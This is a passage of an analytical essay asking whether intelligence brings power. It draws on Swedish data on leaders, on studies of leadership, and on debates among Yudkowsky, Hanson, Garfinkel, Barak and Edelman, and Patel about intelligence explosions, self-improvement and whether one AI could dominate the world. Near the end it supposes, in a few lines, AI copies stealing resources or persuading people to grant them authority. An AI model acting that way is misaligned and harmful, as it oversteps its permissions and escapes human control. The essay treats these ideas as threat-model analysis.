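People in posts that select on several traits tend to be less extreme on any one of them, for the reason Lewis gives about wealth. But the median large-company head was only in the top 5 percent on all three traits combined, and over 60,000 men in the sample did at least as well. More than 100 times as many of those men were in lower-level management as were heading a large company. It seems unlikely that nearly all of them didn't want the top job, so experience, contacts and luck must matter a lot too.

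High scorers are still more likely to run a large company. About 17 percent of large-company heads were in the top 4 percent for cognitive ability, so a man in that group was roughly four times as likely as the average man to have such a job. His chance was tiny, though, because there are so few of these jobs.

### Does ability help once someone is in charge?

The Swedish averages show who reaches a post, not whether abler mayors get more done or abler chief executives make their companies grow. Voters or boards might favour clever candidates for good reasons, or just because they interview well.

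Judge, Colbert and Ilies addressed this more directly in *Intelligence and Leadership*, a 2004 meta-analysis of 151 samples. The average correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, or 0.27 after they corrected for the narrow range of ability among people who become leaders. At 0.27, intelligence accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in leadership, a much weaker link than earlier writers had expected. The correlation was about the same whether leadership was measured objectively or rated by other people, which suggests that intelligence does more than create a good impression. But it was stronger when observers judged the leader's intelligence than when the leader took a test, and observers may well credit successful leaders with more intelligence than they have.

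Adams and colleagues also looked at chief executives who moved from one company to another, to see which differences in company policy and performance followed the person. Cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height together explained at most about 3 percent of those differences. Companies under abler chief executives borrowed more and made more acquisitions, but had slightly lower operating returns. The lower returns may only mean that struggling companies look for abler chief executives. A few years of accounts are also a noisy measure of what a manager contributes, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of ability.

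The evidence is stronger for science than for power, mainly because people produce papers and patents themselves but are given posts by others. The science studies also include tests hard enough to separate the top 1 in 100 from the top 1 in 10,000. The Swedish records have the advantage of covering nearly all men of the right age instead of volunteers from talent searches, but their nine-point scores (stanines) don't show the differences among the most able men.

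Posts are also limited in number, unlike discoveries. If every candidate for Sweden's parliament gained 15 IQ points, some of the winners might be different, but the parliament would still have 349 seats. The figures on politicians therefore measure an advantage over rivals.

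## Do these figures show how decisive superintelligence would be?

The studies of earnings, science and power compare people with each other, and nearly all people score within 3 or 4 SD of the mean. A superintelligence would fall outside that range. People who expect it to be decisive therefore often point to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which is bigger than any in the human data.

### The chimpanzee argument

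A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from this gap that better minds bring large returns. He attributes most of the gap to how the brain works rather than to its size. As he reads the fossil record, brains grew at a steady or slightly rising pace, with no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last. The human brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being useful, our ancestors could have evolved smaller, more efficient brains that did the same thinking. Their brains grew instead. This is decent evidence that returns did not fall sharply as human intelligence evolved, though Yudkowsky admits that it doesn't measure how large they were.

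He also accepts that individual brains don't deserve all the credit. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and have cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and tools that build up over generations because people learn from one another. The more we credit the Moon landing to writing, the less we can credit it to individual brains. If cumulative culture was a threshold that humans crossed once, a more intelligent AI couldn't gain by crossing it again.

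Yudkowsky answers that culture and intelligence work together, since chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly to one another would probably still never understand linear algebra. He adds that humans may be only slightly over the threshold for sharing knowledge, since we spend years teaching each person what an AI could copy in full. He concedes that the first bit of sharing may have brought most of the benefit, but finds it very hard to believe that we have passed every such threshold.

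People have never been able to use the gains from their inventions to redesign their own brains, but an AI could. Yudkowsky uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He compares this with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If each round of self-improvement makes possible another round k times as large, then with a k of 0.5, all the rounds together add up to twice the first, and the gains shrink toward zero. With a k of 1.2, the first ten rounds add up to about 26 times the first, and each round is larger than the one before.

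The speed of growth also depends on the length of each round. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes because it relied on a small share of neutrons that appear after a delay. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, rewriting its own code would be a short round and building a chip factory would be a long one. Yudkowsky expects a k well above 1 with short rounds, but he presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

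### Small steps and sudden jumps

The economist Robin Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson from human evolution. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he argues that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates. At first, the difference let humans innovate faster without making them directly better at much. They then beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may have needed only a small change in the brain to begin. If so, the Moon landing mostly reflects culture that accumulated over a very long time.

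Hanson also thinks that progress comes from many small improvements spread over a whole economy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gives the example of locomotives, where the biggest jumps in the speed or efficiency of the best model make up a small part of the total rise over time. An AI project that improved in this way would depend on thousands of advances made elsewhere, and its rivals could use them too.

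Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about how easily improvements spread. In Yudkowsky's example, China grew faster than Australia because it could import existing knowledge. Chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, so they fell further behind. An AI company would be more like the humans if it kept its methods secret or if they worked only in its own systems.

Hanson says that people who expect one AI to overtake the world often assume that the modest wage gains of smarter people vastly understate what they produce in tasks such as AI research. He disagrees. Shockley's salary comparison suggests that wages do understate research output, though hardly by enough for one small team to outpace everyone else. But Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites look much weaker than his assertions. Hanson also said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly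 because he expected steady progress, and that forecast looks much less plausible now.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, re-examined the classic arguments made by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separates the claim that human-level AI will emerge suddenly from the claim that it will then improve explosively, which people often treat as one. He discussed the first claim at length with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. In the "brain in a box" scenario, AI has fairly little effect on the world until, within perhaps a day or a month, a single system appears that is about as capable as a person at nearly everything. Garfinkel put the probability of such a jump below 10 percent, but called the number somewhat made up.

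He thought it more likely that AI would take over more tasks each year. The first system able to do everything a person can do would already be far better than people at most tasks, but it would exist alongside many other very capable systems. He took the chimpanzee comparison seriously, since few generations and probably few mutations separate us from ancestors who could do very little. He wanted an argument that AI development resembles human evolution in the relevant way, and said such an argument could raise his estimate.

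Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety a high priority. One reader objected there that even in a fairly slow transition, a modest jump might be enough to leave one system dominant. Whether it would be enough depends on how fast everyone is improving. A project that is seven days ahead has a lead of about 1 percent if capability doubles every year, but is 128 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles every day.

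### Why aren't leaders geniuses?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue more directly from human data. They say that if rapid information processing were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders should come from the top 0.1 percent in cognitive ability, which starts at about 3 standard deviations above the mean. The Swedish politicians and chief executives score far below that, and lower than doctors.

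One reader replied on the forum LessWrong, where Barak and Edelman also posted the essay, that any other trait that matters will pull down the average ability of leaders, as Lewis argues about the rich. The heads of large Swedish companies have about the average ability that the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3 would predict. For the most powerful one person in a thousand to average +3 SD, the correlation between ability and power would have to be about 0.9. The Swedish scores rule out the view that ability is nearly all that counts, but few people held that view anyway. The same reader added that even if luck and charisma decide who succeeds between +2 and +5 SD, ability far beyond that range could still bring large gains.

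Barak and Edelman's second argument doesn't depend on test scores. Forecasters with powerful computers easily beat simple rules at predicting tomorrow's weather, but a few weeks ahead nobody can do much better than the seasonal average. If companies and countries are similarly unpredictable, a superintelligence would gain little from making ten-year plans and most from work that someone can check quickly, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive, and they think that people with AI engineers could compete successfully with an AI that has long-term plans.

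Training may also favour short tasks. Suppose an AI learns only from whether it completes the task, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete a 10-step task about 60 percent of the time but a 100-step task only 0.6 percent of the time, so it will have few successes to learn from on long tasks.

Good leaders don't need to see ten years ahead, which weakens the argument about planning. They can make a decision, see what happens and adjust. If an AI chief executive's decisions left a company 1 percent better off each month than a human's would, the company would be 3.3 times as well off after ten years, without any long-range prediction. Barak and Edelman's division of jobs is also open to question. As one commenter on the essay pointed out, mathematicians can pursue a research programme for decades, while many chief executives worry mainly about the next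 quarter.

### Ten standard deviations above the mean

If we extend the log-earnings equation beyond the human range, it gives incomes that plenty of people already earn, and few of those people have decisive power over anything. If b1 is 0.15, someone 10 SD above the mean would earn e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as much as the average person. If b1 is 0.3, they would earn e^3, or about 20, times as much. Starting from 40,000 a year, that is about 180,000 or 800,000.

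Neither number is a forecast. An IQ of 250 would be 10 SD above the mean, and on a normal curve about one person in 10^23 would reach it. 10^23 is roughly a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived. No test could distinguish such a person from someone at +8 SD, so nobody can say what abilities "+10 SD" refers to.

Even if the scale did extend that far, a small bend in the curve would greatly change the result. Suppose we add or subtract 0.01 × ability² in the equation with a b1 of 0.15. At +2 SD this changes earnings by only 4 percent, which would be easy to miss in an ordinary survey. At +10 SD, predicted earnings are 12 times the average if we add the term and 1.6 times if we subtract it.

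The equation also describes one person in a labour market full of other people. A very able person still has one body and one working day, but a company can run many copies of an AI at once, or run each copy faster. If a thousand copies each produced 4.5 times as much as a person and didn't get in each other's way, they could do the work of 4,500 people. We might learn nothing about this from their earnings, because if several companies offered similar systems, competition would push the price of the work down towards the cost of running the computers, even while total output rose sharply.

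Yudkowsky expects less from speed than from better ways of thinking, since he doesn't regard sped-up humans as superintelligent. He expects copying to help a great deal, because people combine their efforts so poorly. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played an online chess match against Garry Kasparov, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move, and Kasparov won. Copies of an AI could have given every team member the best player's skill. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kasparov was reading the other side's discussions.

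### Authority, trust and copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects to how people define intelligence in this debate. If it means the ability to achieve goals across many domains, then Donald Trump may be the most intelligent person in the world, and a superintelligence is powerful by definition. If it means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Patel suggests that extreme power might correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. This is wrong for Swedish chief executives, since cognitive ability had over twice the weight of height in predicting who got the job, but nobody has comparable data on heads of state.

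Patel attributes power to authority and trust, which get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate. Patel also cites Jones, who contrasts the modest benefits of IQ to individuals with its much larger benefits to nations. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

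Readers replied that the contrast does not hold for AI. One system can run as thousands of nearly identical copies that share memories and goals, so it is already a collective, and its copies can communicate with each other more easily than with people. It could also combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, a combination few humans have.

This seems right, since a firm staffed by copies of one model would be both Patel's automated firm and a single AI. But it doesn't explain how the copies would get authority. They would still need customers, contracts and permission to act, unless they could steal what they needed or persuade people to hand it over. Patel's view isn't especially reassuring either, because firms that outcompete everyone else lawfully could still end up controlling most of the economy.

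### The evidence from 2026

Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that only the speed of thought holds back theoretical mathematics, whereas physicists have to wait for particle accelerators and astronomers for telescopes. Events in 2026 fit this well. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, although human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. In August the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems.

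One of the ten results on Aaronson's list concerns a question about quantum games that his colleague Henry Yuen had worked on as a student. Another shows that it is hard to compute even a rough answer to the Closest Vector Problem, the task of finding the point in a regular grid nearest to a given point. The model also constructed non-sofic groups, which are infinite algebraic structures that finite ones can't approximate. In the discussion of *Against intelligence*, a LessWrong post, one participant had argued that the hard part is usually generating new possibilities and rarely picking out the right answer. AI can now generate new possibilities too, at least in mathematics.

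So greater ability still brings benefits beyond the level of the best human mathematicians. Barak and Edelman could reply that they expected AI to excel at this kind of work, because a computer can check a finished proof. A theorem also gives its discoverer very little power over anyone else.

AI research is a more direct test of cognitive reinvestment, because better AI can speed up further AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has begun to study this at Anthropic, a leading AI company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

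We would need to measure several speed-ups in a row to estimate k, because a k of 0.5 could produce a single burst of faster progress that then levels off, while a k above 1 would make each speed-up lead to a larger one. Yudkowsky's scenario also needs one project to get far ahead of the rest, and evidence from a single company can't show whether its rivals are speeding up just as much.

No matter how a company finds a drug, it still has to give it to patients and watch what happens to them over months or years. Suppose that finding a drug normally takes four years and testing it takes six. An AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to six. Making the AI a thousand times more intelligent would save no more time unless it also shortened the testing.

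Yudkowsky argues that a clever system would work on removing such bottlenecks. For instance, it might predict which drugs will fail, so that companies run fewer hopeless trials. He also thought that if an AI could work out the structures of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, and the nanotechnology has not arrived. But AlphaFold is a narrow tool, and Yudkowsky had in mind a general system that would also design new proteins, order them from laboratories and build with them.
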